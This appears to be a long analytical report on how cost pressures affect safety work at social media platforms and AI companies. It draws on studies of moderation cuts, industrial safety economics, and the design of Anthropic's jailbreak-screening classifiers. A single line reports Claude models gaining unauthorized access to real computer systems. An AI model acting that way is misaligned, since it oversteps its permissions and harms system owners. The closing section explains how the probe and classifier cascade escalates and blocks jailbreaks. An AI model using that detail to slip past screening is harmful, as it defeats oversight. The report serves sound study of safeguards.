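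Appeals should not be counted among the early cuts. The claim that Twitter cut its global appeals team comes from unnamed sources, and Irwin said appeals staffing had grown. Meta has said people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, and 凤凰网 reports that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals. Reviews of users' reports about other people's posts were less protected from cuts, at least on Facebook. This may be because a wrongly banned user has a strong reason to keep complaining, while someone who reports a stranger's post may never find out whether anyone read the report.

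Platforms generally kept automated detection, and both Meta and TikTok expanded it. TikTok says automated tools already take down more than 85% of the content it removes. But some of the people who maintain such tools lost their jobs, including Ingle and safety engineers at X. X also stopped working with an outside company that had helped it detect child sexual abuse material. It told NBC that it would use its own technology instead, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). A platform can therefore still have automated screening after changing the system or losing the engineers who keep it accurate.

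Legal duties gave safety work some protection from cuts. Safety workers told Platformer in 2025 that new laws had forced their companies to pay attention to child safety, and that they were busy building age checks and systems to detect grooming. Yet X reduced the number of EU languages its moderators covered while the EU's platform law was in force. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to conduct privacy reviews, but the company still planned to automate most risk assessments, including privacy reviews that people had carried out. Decisions about risk reviews for EU users stayed at Meta's headquarters in Ireland, which partly shielded them from the change.

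### Was saving money the reason?

Companies rarely give cost as the reason for a safety cut. In the table, "stated" means the company or its leader cited money, "reported" means journalists' sources did, and "inferred" means the circumstances suggest money was the motive.

| Episode | Cost as a motive | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter layoffs, November 2022 | Stated | Losses of $4 million a day |
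| Twitter safety cuts, January 2023 | Inferred | Low volume and merged teams |
| Meta and Google layoffs, 2022–23 | Stated for the whole company, inferred for safety teams | Hiring had outrun growth |
| X's moderators and languages, 2023–24 | Inferred | The European Commission had to ask for one |
| Meta's fact-checking, January 2025 | Inferred | Fewer mistakes and freer speech |
| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Inferred | Simpler decisions |
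| Meta's AI moderation, 2026 | Reported; Meta denies it | Better enforcement |
| TikTok, 2025–26 | Inferred, though TikTok cited "efficiency" in February 2025 | Fewer, larger hubs |

Political pressure best explains Meta's changes in January 2025. They came just after Donald Trump's election victory, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a "cultural tipping point", and Platformer argues that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to win Trump's favour. Republican hearings in Congress had also made companies wary of removing political posts. But politics explains little about TikTok's decision to move work out of Britain or the 2026 AI moderation plan, which covers scams and illegal drug sales that no party defends.

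A political decision can still save money. Roberts makes this point in Futurism's *Suspicious Compliance* by asking why a company with no reason to moderate rigorously would pay so many moderators. On this view, Meta may have changed its rules for other reasons, but once it had, it no longer needed some of its spending on enforcement.

Musk's opinions about speech clearly mattered at Twitter, but they may have affected which teams he cut more than how many people he cut. The company lost two-thirds of its employees, while trust and safety lost about a third of its staff. The two figures cover different periods and may count contractors differently, but they don't suggest that safety as a whole lost a larger share than the rest of the company. A new owner with heavy debts would have cut deeply whatever he thought of moderation. Musk's views more likely help explain why the policy staff lost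 so many people.

Earlier overhiring is a good explanation for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Technology companies cut nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and more than 101,000 in the first weeks of 2023. Most of those jobs were unconnected with safety, and the heads of both Meta and Google said they had hired for growth that did not last. According to Gergely, Meta had returned to its 2022 headcount by 2025, but we can't tell from that total whether it rebuilt its safety teams. If it hired mostly engineers for new products, its moderation teams would have stayed smaller even after total headcount recovered.

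Better automation is harder to separate from cost as a reason for reducing human review, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than people may also be cheaper. Meta's claim that its models outperform its reviewers could be true even if the company hurried because of the savings. But Facebook was still leaving some user reports unreviewed in 2023, which is a reason for caution. A company can get used to less human review without having shown that its machines are good enough.

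Meta and TikTok also argue that AI spares moderators from looking at disturbing material. This is a real benefit, since some of these jobs involve watching violence or abuse for hours, but it cannot justify the whole change. Meta also wants AI to handle scams, which are rarely graphic, and under TikTok's British plan, moderators elsewhere would still watch some of the videos.

The report of billions in savings is the strongest evidence that cost drove Meta's 2026 programme, although it comes from unnamed sources and Meta rejects their explanation. Meta was under no financial strain. Gergely puts its annual revenue at $228 billion and its profit at $68 billion. A saving of $2 billion a year (an assumed figure, since the reports say only "billions") would equal about 3% of that profit. According to the Financial Times' sources, Meta cut moderation to help pay for its investments in AI, whereas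 Twitter made its cuts while its owner was warning of bankruptcy.

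## What happened on the platforms after the cuts?

Hate speech on X rose by about half after Musk bought the company, but researchers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the staff cuts. Meta says AI makes fewer moderation mistakes than people do, but some of its employees say the new system is failing. It is hard to determine what caused the rise at X or how well Meta's system works, partly because a company that monitors less finds less harm to report.

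### Hate speech and fake accounts on X

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) studied English-language posts from January 2022 to June 9, 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. They collected posts containing slurs at random times each day, then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to remove posts that were probably harmless. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, and 91 were clearly harmful. They also collected posts containing common words such as "thing", to see whether people were simply posting more.

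After the purchase, the average weekly number of hate posts rose by 50%, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. Weekly likes on hate posts rose by 70%, which is evidence against Musk's claim that fewer people were seeing them. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, by 260%, compared with 42% for racist slurs and about 30% for homophobic ones. Part of the increase came from a spike in April 2023, when a beer company featured a transgender woman in an advertisement. The overall rise was still 44% without the busiest week.

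The direction of the change is better established than its size. An earlier study with the same lead author, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), found that hate speech roughly doubled just after the purchase. Its word list included a common insult about intelligence, which the later study dropped because people often used it without attacking an identity group. According to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a 62% rise in slurs against transgender people, far below the 260% figure. *X-posing Free Speech* (Arun, Chhatani and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 10 million tweets and also found increases in some kinds of hate, particularly against LGBTQ+ people and liberals.

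Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots", but Hickey and colleagues found no sign that he did. They looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same material or posted at the same times. By all three measures, such accounts were about as active after Musk bought Twitter as before. A random sample of accounts from after the purchase also looked more like bots than one from before, although each sample contained only 100 accounts.

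### What caused the rise?

Hate speech on X began to rise shortly before Musk bought the platform, which was also before the mass layoffs of November 2022. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser moderation because Musk had said he would reduce it. They do not claim that any particular decision at X caused the increase.

Several other things changed at about the same time as the staffing. The United States held midterm elections in November 2022. X let banned users return, more than 62,000 of them worldwide according to media reports, and told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that it had not given reinstated accounts any extra scrutiny. In April 2023, it deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Even a fully staffed moderation team would have removed fewer transphobic posts under the new policy. A before-and-after comparison measures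 the combined effect of the staffing cuts and these other changes.

Comparing languages would be a better test. X's moderators stopped covering four EU languages between October 2023 and March 2024, so researchers could have checked whether hate speech rose faster in those languages than in the ones they still covered. Hickey and colleagues studied only English, and their data ended before October 2023.

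Moderation of hate speech was also weak before the cuts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, about five weeks before Musk bought Twitter. Native speakers of eight languages labelled a sample of 540,000. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had been no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate. Musk owned the company for most of that time, but the old moderation team was still in place for roughly the first month and left even obvious calls for violence online.

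If Twitter's reviewers were removing little hate speech, losing them may have done less harm than the size of the layoffs suggests. The company had been much better at removing scams, which were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, so the cuts could have done more damage there. Hickey and colleagues did not measure scams directly, but they found that posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often contain spam, had been declining before the purchase and rose afterwards.

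### The EU's moderation records

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision that affects a user in the EU to a public database, and to publish summary reports. In principle, these records could show whether moderation became slower or more automated after a cut.

In practice, the platforms' records of their moderation decisions are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million records from eight platforms with the companies' own summaries for the second half of 2025. X sent no records on 52 days, and half of the records it sent arrived more than 30 days after the decision. It labelled nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it made them almost instantly. Meta's summaries for Facebook and Instagram described extensive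 automation, but the company marked no records as fully automated, so nobody could use the records to find out how much work Meta had moved from people to AI.

An earlier study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.58 billion records in the database from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. Platforms had described special measures for the elections in their risk reports, yet the researchers found no meaningful change in moderation. They could not tell whether the companies had done little or the database had failed to record what they did. A reduction in staff might therefore leave no clear trace in the database either.

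### Meta and its employees

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's move to AI moderation had been "a mess". They said the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee said even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help. Another tried to contact certain teams and learned that they no longer existed.

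Reports differ on how much staff the remaining "skeleton teams" have lost. Harrison Dupré writes that some have two-thirds or half of their former staff, but *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of teams "cut by at times half or two-thirds of their staff". The Guardian's wording is the better evidence, so the worst-hit teams probably kept only a third of their staff. The description came from one employee and applied to some teams, so it doesn't give the size of the cut across Meta.

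Meta replied that in its latest tests, AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. The statement gave no results for individual languages or types of violation and did not explain how Meta identified mistakes.

Both sides' accounts may be biased. The employees were anonymous, and people who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. Meta ran its own tests and, according to the Financial Times' sources, could save billions of dollars from the change. But the employees' account matches earlier reports. According to The Decoder, an insider told the Financial Times in June that the models were removing harmless posts or "shadow-banning" them. Shadow-banning means showing a post to fewer people without telling its author, who cannot appeal against a ban they don't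 know about.

In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. In March, Meta had said that people would keep a large role in appeals over disabled accounts. People may still decide some of these appeals, but users whom an automated system turns away first might never reach a person.

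### How both accounts can be true

Moderation decisions can improve on average while getting worse for some users. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Meta makes a million moderation decisions, of which 900,000 are routine. The other 100,000 are difficult because the post is ambiguous or in a language the AI handles badly.

| | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
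| 900,000 routine decisions | 90,000 (10%) | 67,500 (7.5%) |
| 100,000 difficult decisions | 10,000 (10%) | 19,500 (19.5%) |
| All decisions | 100,000 | 87,000 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as Meta reports, but nearly twice as many on the difficult cases. An employee who moderated content in a smaller language would see the system getting much worse, and so would anyone handling appeals, since users are more likely to contest a decision that was hard to get right.

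There is some evidence that AI moderation makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. Tonneau and colleagues tested several classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, on their labelled tweets. None could find most of the hate speech without also flagging many harmless posts, and they performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. Some participants in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages with little training data, advised against using multilingual models, which they said misread linguistic context. Meta's models may do better because they are newer and were trained on its own reviewers' past decisions. But that training data will contain fewer examples in languages where Meta employed few reviewers.

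Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. About 0.29% of the tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' study were hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been 99.7% accurate. Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags.

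Platforms have to report all three to the EU. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the second half of 2025, before Meta announced its newer AI systems.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

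According to Meta's figures, Facebook's automated systems were almost perfectly accurate but missed 48 of every 100 violations. If such a system found 10% more, it would catch about 57 and miss 43. This is only an illustration, because Meta's 10% figure compares its new AI with human reviewers, and Meta has not said what share of violations those reviewers catch.

The figures are a poor basis for ranking the platforms because each company calculates its own. YouTube's recall would mean it missed nearly every violation, which is hard to believe of a service that reported taking 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative. X's results look excellent but cover only 7 of the EU's 24 official languages.

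### Why less detection can look like less harm

Companies usually count the harm they detect, and that number depends on how hard they look. Suppose users post 1,000 violations a month and a company finds 80% of them, so it reports 800. The company then cuts its detection work and finds only 40%. If violations rise to 1,500, it reports 600. Its published count falls by a quarter, while the number of violations it misses rises from 200 to 900.

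Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop searching for many less severe violations could have this effect. It could also reduce mistakes, because a company that removes fewer posts has fewer chances to remove one wrongly. Changing the rules has a similar result, since a post that no longer breaks a rule isn't counted, even if it upsets as many people as before.

User reports are only a partial substitute. People may stop reporting posts if they think nobody will read the reports, as was often the case on Facebook after 2020. A fall in reports could mean that the platform has become safer or that users have given up on reporting.

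Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were continuing to fall. But Hickey and colleagues point out that X may not define hate speech as researchers do, since it came to treat "cisgender", a standard term for people who are not transgender, as a slur.

The best solution is for outsiders to take a random sample of posts and judge it themselves, as Tonneau and colleagues did. Their count of hateful tweets did not depend on what Twitter had detected. But this method needs access to the platform's data, which X made much harder to get. Hickey and colleagues lost access partway through their study. For 2023, they had ordinary posts from only five minutes of each day, down from 25 minutes for most of 2022.

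### Advertisers, fines and users

In August 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, claiming that the group had cost it "tens of millions of dollars" by causing leading advertisers to leave, according to APC. The case was about the group's research on hate speech, and a court dismissed it in March 2024. X had an interest in claiming a large loss, but the claim suggests that advertisers cared about hate speech on the platform, or at least about publicity over it.

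Better moderation might have cost a similar amount. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets by how likely they are to be hateful and how much attention they are getting, and people review the top-ranked ones. Preventing 80% of users' exposure to English-language hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue, or $66 million on Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Covering all eight languages in the study would have cost 7.9%, or about $400 million. With the number of moderators X reported in late 2023, the same system would have prevented about a quarter of the exposure, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

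These estimates assume that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, which may be hard in practice. They also cover only hate speech in text. But they suggest that the number of reviewers limited Twitter more than the quality of its classifiers did. Although the AI was bad at making final decisions, it ranked tweets well, placing about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of its scores.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not for employing too few moderators. It was the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act. A separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues wrote in 2026.

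Some users left X for Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky, but overall activity had not fallen by mid-2023. English-language posting was 8% higher after the purchase than before. A smaller group of users posting more, or more bots, could have produced this increase, so the number of posts is an imperfect guide to the number of people.

Meta cancelled the layoffs planned for November 2026, but it did not restore the jobs cut in May or stop automating moderation. Employees described the "skeleton teams" to the Guardian that November.

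## Does the platform record carry over to AI services?

The platform record only partly carries over to AI services. AI companies have stronger commercial reasons than social media companies to keep some safeguards, but outsiders are less likely to notice if an AI company weakens its safeguards.

### How the two businesses differ

Most social media users pay nothing, while some AI companies earn most of their money from businesses. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files has its own reasons to want monitoring. For example, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes automated checks for stolen login details, which protect customers whose accounts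 are being used by thieves. Businesses have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, and they care about price. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

AI companies may also be liable for more of the harm than platforms are. In the United States, a 1996 law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model, so the provider may find it harder to claim that protection. AI agents can also cause harm through the actions they take. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

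Some misuse of AI could be catastrophic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep safeguards against biological weapons and major cyberattacks, but a much weaker reason to keep safeguards against romance scams.

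Other differences make AI safeguards easier to cut. Researchers could count hateful tweets because tweets are public, but usually only the user and the provider can see a conversation with a chatbot. Outsiders can test a chatbot's classifiers by sending it forbidden requests, but they cannot check whether anyone reads the flagged conversations.

Free users also cost AI companies more than they cost platforms, because every chatbot answer requires inference, while a platform can show someone another post for almost nothing. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, according to the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cites. Meta cut human moderation even though it made a profit of about 30 cents per dollar of revenue.

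The paying customers of AI services may want less monitoring. On X, advertisers objected to hate speech, which gave the company a financial reason to moderate. Anthropic faced the opposite complaint in 2026, when it began keeping all traffic on its new Fable 5 model for 30 days. The rule overrode earlier zero data retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use the model on those terms.

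In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets businesses store the data in their own cloud accounts. Its automated monitoring sends flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. OpenAI had introduced a similar storage option a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*. In response to the objections, Anthropic changed who holds the data and who reviews the flags, but it did not abandon monitoring.

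### Evidence from other industries

Airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants have much longer safety records than AI companies. Researchers have used these records to study whether safety gets worse when money is short.

Airlines tend to have more accidents after less profitable years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model treats accidents as rare random events whose rate depends on the airline's operating margin in the previous year, along with its routes, experience and other conditions. She used the previous year's margin so that profits lost because of an accident wouldn't be mistaken for its cause. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures at early-1980s rates.

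That estimate fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But the relationship was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the relationship exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

Rose found the strongest link among the smaller airlines in her sample and no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Data on near-accidents and other hazards from 1981 to 1986 showed the same difference. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may have easier access to money or face closer supervision from the aviation regulator. If AI companies are similar, small hosts of open-weight models are a greater concern than Anthropic or Google.

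Lack of cash also appears to make workplaces more dangerous. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US injury records for 2002 to 2009 with companies' accounts. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year.

Debt and injuries could have a common cause, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash companies had:

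- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere.
- In the financial crisis, injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt to repay in 2008, just as borrowing became difficult.
- When oil prices rose, injuries fell at workplaces that did not produce oil but belonged to oil producers.

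The three events imply 8.4% to 11.9% fewer injuries for a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow. The crisis comparison is the weakest, because injury trends at the two groups of workplaces differed before the crisis. The oil comparison covers only 19 affected companies. But the three events mostly affected different companies, so it is hard to think of one other explanation for all three results.

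Anthropic has plenty of cash, so this kind of pressure hardly applies to it. But its shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so it now faces investors' quarterly expectations. The accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had about 12% more injuries than others. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending or where each employee produced more. Similarly, Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were far above or far below target, according to Brigham Young University. Managers may be most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would be enough to reach the target.

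Safety can also worsen in a boom. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, compared quarterly prices for 16 metals with injuries at US mines. They chose metals because a single mine has little influence on world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. At that rate, a 20% price rise would mean about 3% more injuries per worker. Each hour spent on training or maintenance instead of mining costs more in lost output when metal prices are higher.

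The same study found that a mine became safer when the price rose for a different metal that its owner produced at another mine. The owner had more cash, but time spent on safety at the first mine was no more expensive than before. This explains how both a shortage of money and a surge in demand can make work more dangerous. AI companies with more demand than their chips can serve are in a similar position to a mine in a boom.

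Nuclear power is the main counterexample. Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety did not worsen at the reactors that were sold, and it seemed to improve. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrected problems in the data and found a much smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. The improvement is therefore doubtful, but neither study found that competition made reactors less safe.

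Hausman thinks the reason is that a shutdown is very expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once built, so the owner loses a lot of profit every day it is offline. She adds that this depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly. An AI company has a similar incentive to prevent failures that would interrupt its service or drive away large customers. The incentive is much weaker when a failure harms a third party without interrupting the service.

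Most of these effects are modest, around 5% to 15%. But they are changes in injuries and accidents, and a company could cut its safety spending by far more than 10% before injuries rose by 10%.

### A simple decision rule

These incentives fit into a simple rule. A company that considers only its own interests keeps a safeguard if

**v + p × L > c + f**

Here v is what the company earns from the safeguard's value to customers, and p is the reduction in the chance of a serious incident. L is what the incident would cost the company, c is the cost of running the safeguard, and f is the sales the company loses because of it. All the amounts cover the same period, such as a year.

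As an invented example, suppose customers place no value on a safeguard, so v is zero. The safeguard costs $10 million a year to run and $5 million in lost sales, and it lowers the chance of an incident by 2 percentage points. If the incident would cost the company $500 million, the safeguard is worth 2% of that, or $10 million, to the company. That is less than the $15 million it costs, so the company cuts it. The company would keep it only if its own loss from the incident were above $750 million. If the same incident would cost society $5 billion, the safeguard is worth $100 million to society and should stay.

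A company's loss may be smaller than society's for several reasons. One is that nobody may trace the harm to the company. If it had to pay the full $5 billion when caught, but had only a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected loss would be $500 million.

Another reason is that a company cannot lose more than it has. If a host is worth $20 million, a safeguard that lowers its yearly chance of ruin by 2 percentage points is worth at most $400,000 a year to its owners, however terrible the incident. If an incident wiped 1% off a $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic, shareholders would lose $15 billion, and the same reduction in risk would be worth $300 million a year. The rule therefore gives very large AI companies a good reason to pay for safeguards against catastrophes that people would trace back to them.

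Some companies may also care about more than their own losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. In the example, a board would keep the safeguard if it weighted society's loss even a fifth as heavily as the company's own. We cannot predict from the rule whether a board will do so when a large customer threatens to leave.

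The hardest number to estimate is p. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged about one fatal accident every six years, so even three decades of records gave imprecise results. AI companies have much shorter records, and their models change every few months. A company knows the running cost from its bills, but an executive who wants to save money can choose a low estimate of p that colleagues will struggle to prove wrong.

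### Six tests for a safeguard

The rule and the evidence suggest six questions to ask about any safeguard.

| Test | Question | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per request | How much computing or staff time does each extra request need? | A high cost makes c grow with traffic |
| Lost sales | Does the safeguard block, delay or put off paying customers? | Objections raise f, while demand for protection raises v |
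| Visibility to outsiders | Could anyone outside the company tell that it had become weaker? | Low visibility reduces the loss the company expects |
| Delay before harm shows | Would a problem appear within days or years? | A long delay makes the loss count for less today |
| Legal duty | Would weakening the safeguard break a law? | Penalties make cutting more expensive |
| Cheaper substitutes | Could something cheaper do most of the work? | A good substitute reduces the extra benefit of the original |

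**Visibility** affects customers as well as regulators. Savage, who studies airline economics, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though passengers care about it a great deal. He attributes this to market failures. Customers who cannot tell a safe service from a slightly less safe one have no reason to pay extra for the safer one, so v may be low even when they want protection.

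Delay matters because a saving appears in this quarter's accounts, while the harm may come after the executive responsible has left. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending may be especially vulnerable to cuts because its benefits build up slowly and are hard to measure. They also note that companies generally do not track their safety spending.

The evidence on legal duty is encouraging but has limits. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raised companies' compensation costs more, in highly unionised industries, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. However, Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an earlier study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They suggest that companies short of money may save in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule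 that inspectors check. Similarly, a law requiring an AI company to have a monitoring team might do little to ensure that the team is large enough.

**Cheaper substitutes** can benefit everyone, but a company may accept one that is too weak. Suppose an automated system could replace the safeguard in the example for $2 million a year instead of $10 million. It loses the same $5 million in sales, but lowers the chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points instead of 2. If an incident would cost the company $500 million, the system prevents an expected loss of $7.5 million and costs $7 million, including lost sales, so the company adopts it. For society, the missing half a percentage point is worth $25 million, much more than the $8 million saved.

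### Removing, thinning and failing to expand

A company can weaken a safeguard in three ways. It can remove it, as Meta did with fact-checking in the United States. It can keep it but do less of it, for example by screening a smaller share of requests or deleting logs sooner. Or it can fail to expand the safeguard as traffic grows.

A company might have a team that reads all 10,000 conversations its classifiers flag each month. Closing the team would remove the safeguard. Halving the team, so that reviewers read only 5,000 conversations, would thin the safeguard. If traffic and flags doubled while the team stayed the same size, reviewers would still read 10,000 conversations but leave another 10,000 unread. Half the flagged conversations would then go unread, the same share as if the company had halved the team, but without a layoff.

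Removing a safeguard entirely is the easiest cut to notice, because a company usually has to change a published policy or tell the people involved. Thinning a safeguard by running fewer checks may require only a change to an internal setting. It is also easier to justify, since the company can drop the least useful checks first and lose little protection at first. If the riskiest tenth of requests contains most of the misuse, screening the rest may look like a waste of money.

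A company may fail to expand its safeguards without ever deciding not to. The mining study suggests that this is most likely when business is good, because people and machines are then most valuable elsewhere. A year-to-year comparison of the safety team's size would not reveal it.

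## Are automated classifiers cheap enough to survive cost cutting?

Classifiers are now so cheap to run that a large AI company would save very little by switching them off. In January 2026, Anthropic described a screening system that adds about 1% to the compute a model needs, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. But a company can weaken a classifier without switching it off, for example by limiting it to a few topics or setting it to flag fewer requests.

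### How Anthropic made screening cheaper

Both versions protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They mainly cover requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules on what the model may and may not help with, and trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

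That version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, so neither saw the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but screening cost 50% more because a larger model now had to read the answers.

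To cut costs, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier cost about a third as much to run, checked all traffic, and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Checking 100 exchanges this way cost about as much as 43 checks by the larger classifier, and most of that cost, the equivalent of 33 checks, came from the smaller one.

The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to score how harmful the exchange looks. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open Google model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly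 21,000 times as many.

The complete system works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the model finishes its answer and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a larger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the larger classifier. If the result is too high, it blocks the answer.

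From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users (a "shadow deployment"). Of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 5.

The probe can be oversuspicious because a false alarm at that stage only uses some compute. Users notice only if the result exceeds the limit once the larger classifier's score is included. Anthropic compares this step to passing a request to a manager.

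### Why the cost depends on the share escalated

The average cost of screening an exchange is

**a + s × b**

Here, a is the cost of the first stage, s is the share of exchanges it escalates, and b is the cost of the larger classifier. When the first stage is a probe, a is close to zero, so the total is almost proportional to s. If a wave of attacks or a new kind of customer doubled the escalated share from 5.5% to 11%, the overhead would rise from about 1% to about 2%.

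A company could save money by raising the probe's threshold until it escalated only 2.75% of traffic. This would cut the overhead by half a percentage point, but the larger classifier would no longer check the exchanges excluded by the higher threshold, which might include some attacks.

Anthropic calculated the 1% figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a small, cheap model, so companies that serve such models gain less from this design.

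### What "40x cheaper" means

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute from the exchange classifier to the final system. The exchange classifier was an intermediate design that used more compute than the 2025 one, so the reduction from the 2025 design is smaller. The table shows their results for all four designs.

| Design | Compute overhead, with the older design as 100 | Production traffic refused |
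|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller and larger classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 1/43 of the compute of the exchange classifier and about 1/29 (3.5%) of the compute of the older design. If the older design adds 23.7% to a model's compute, the final system adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

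The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic for the system it described in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they added the probe. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

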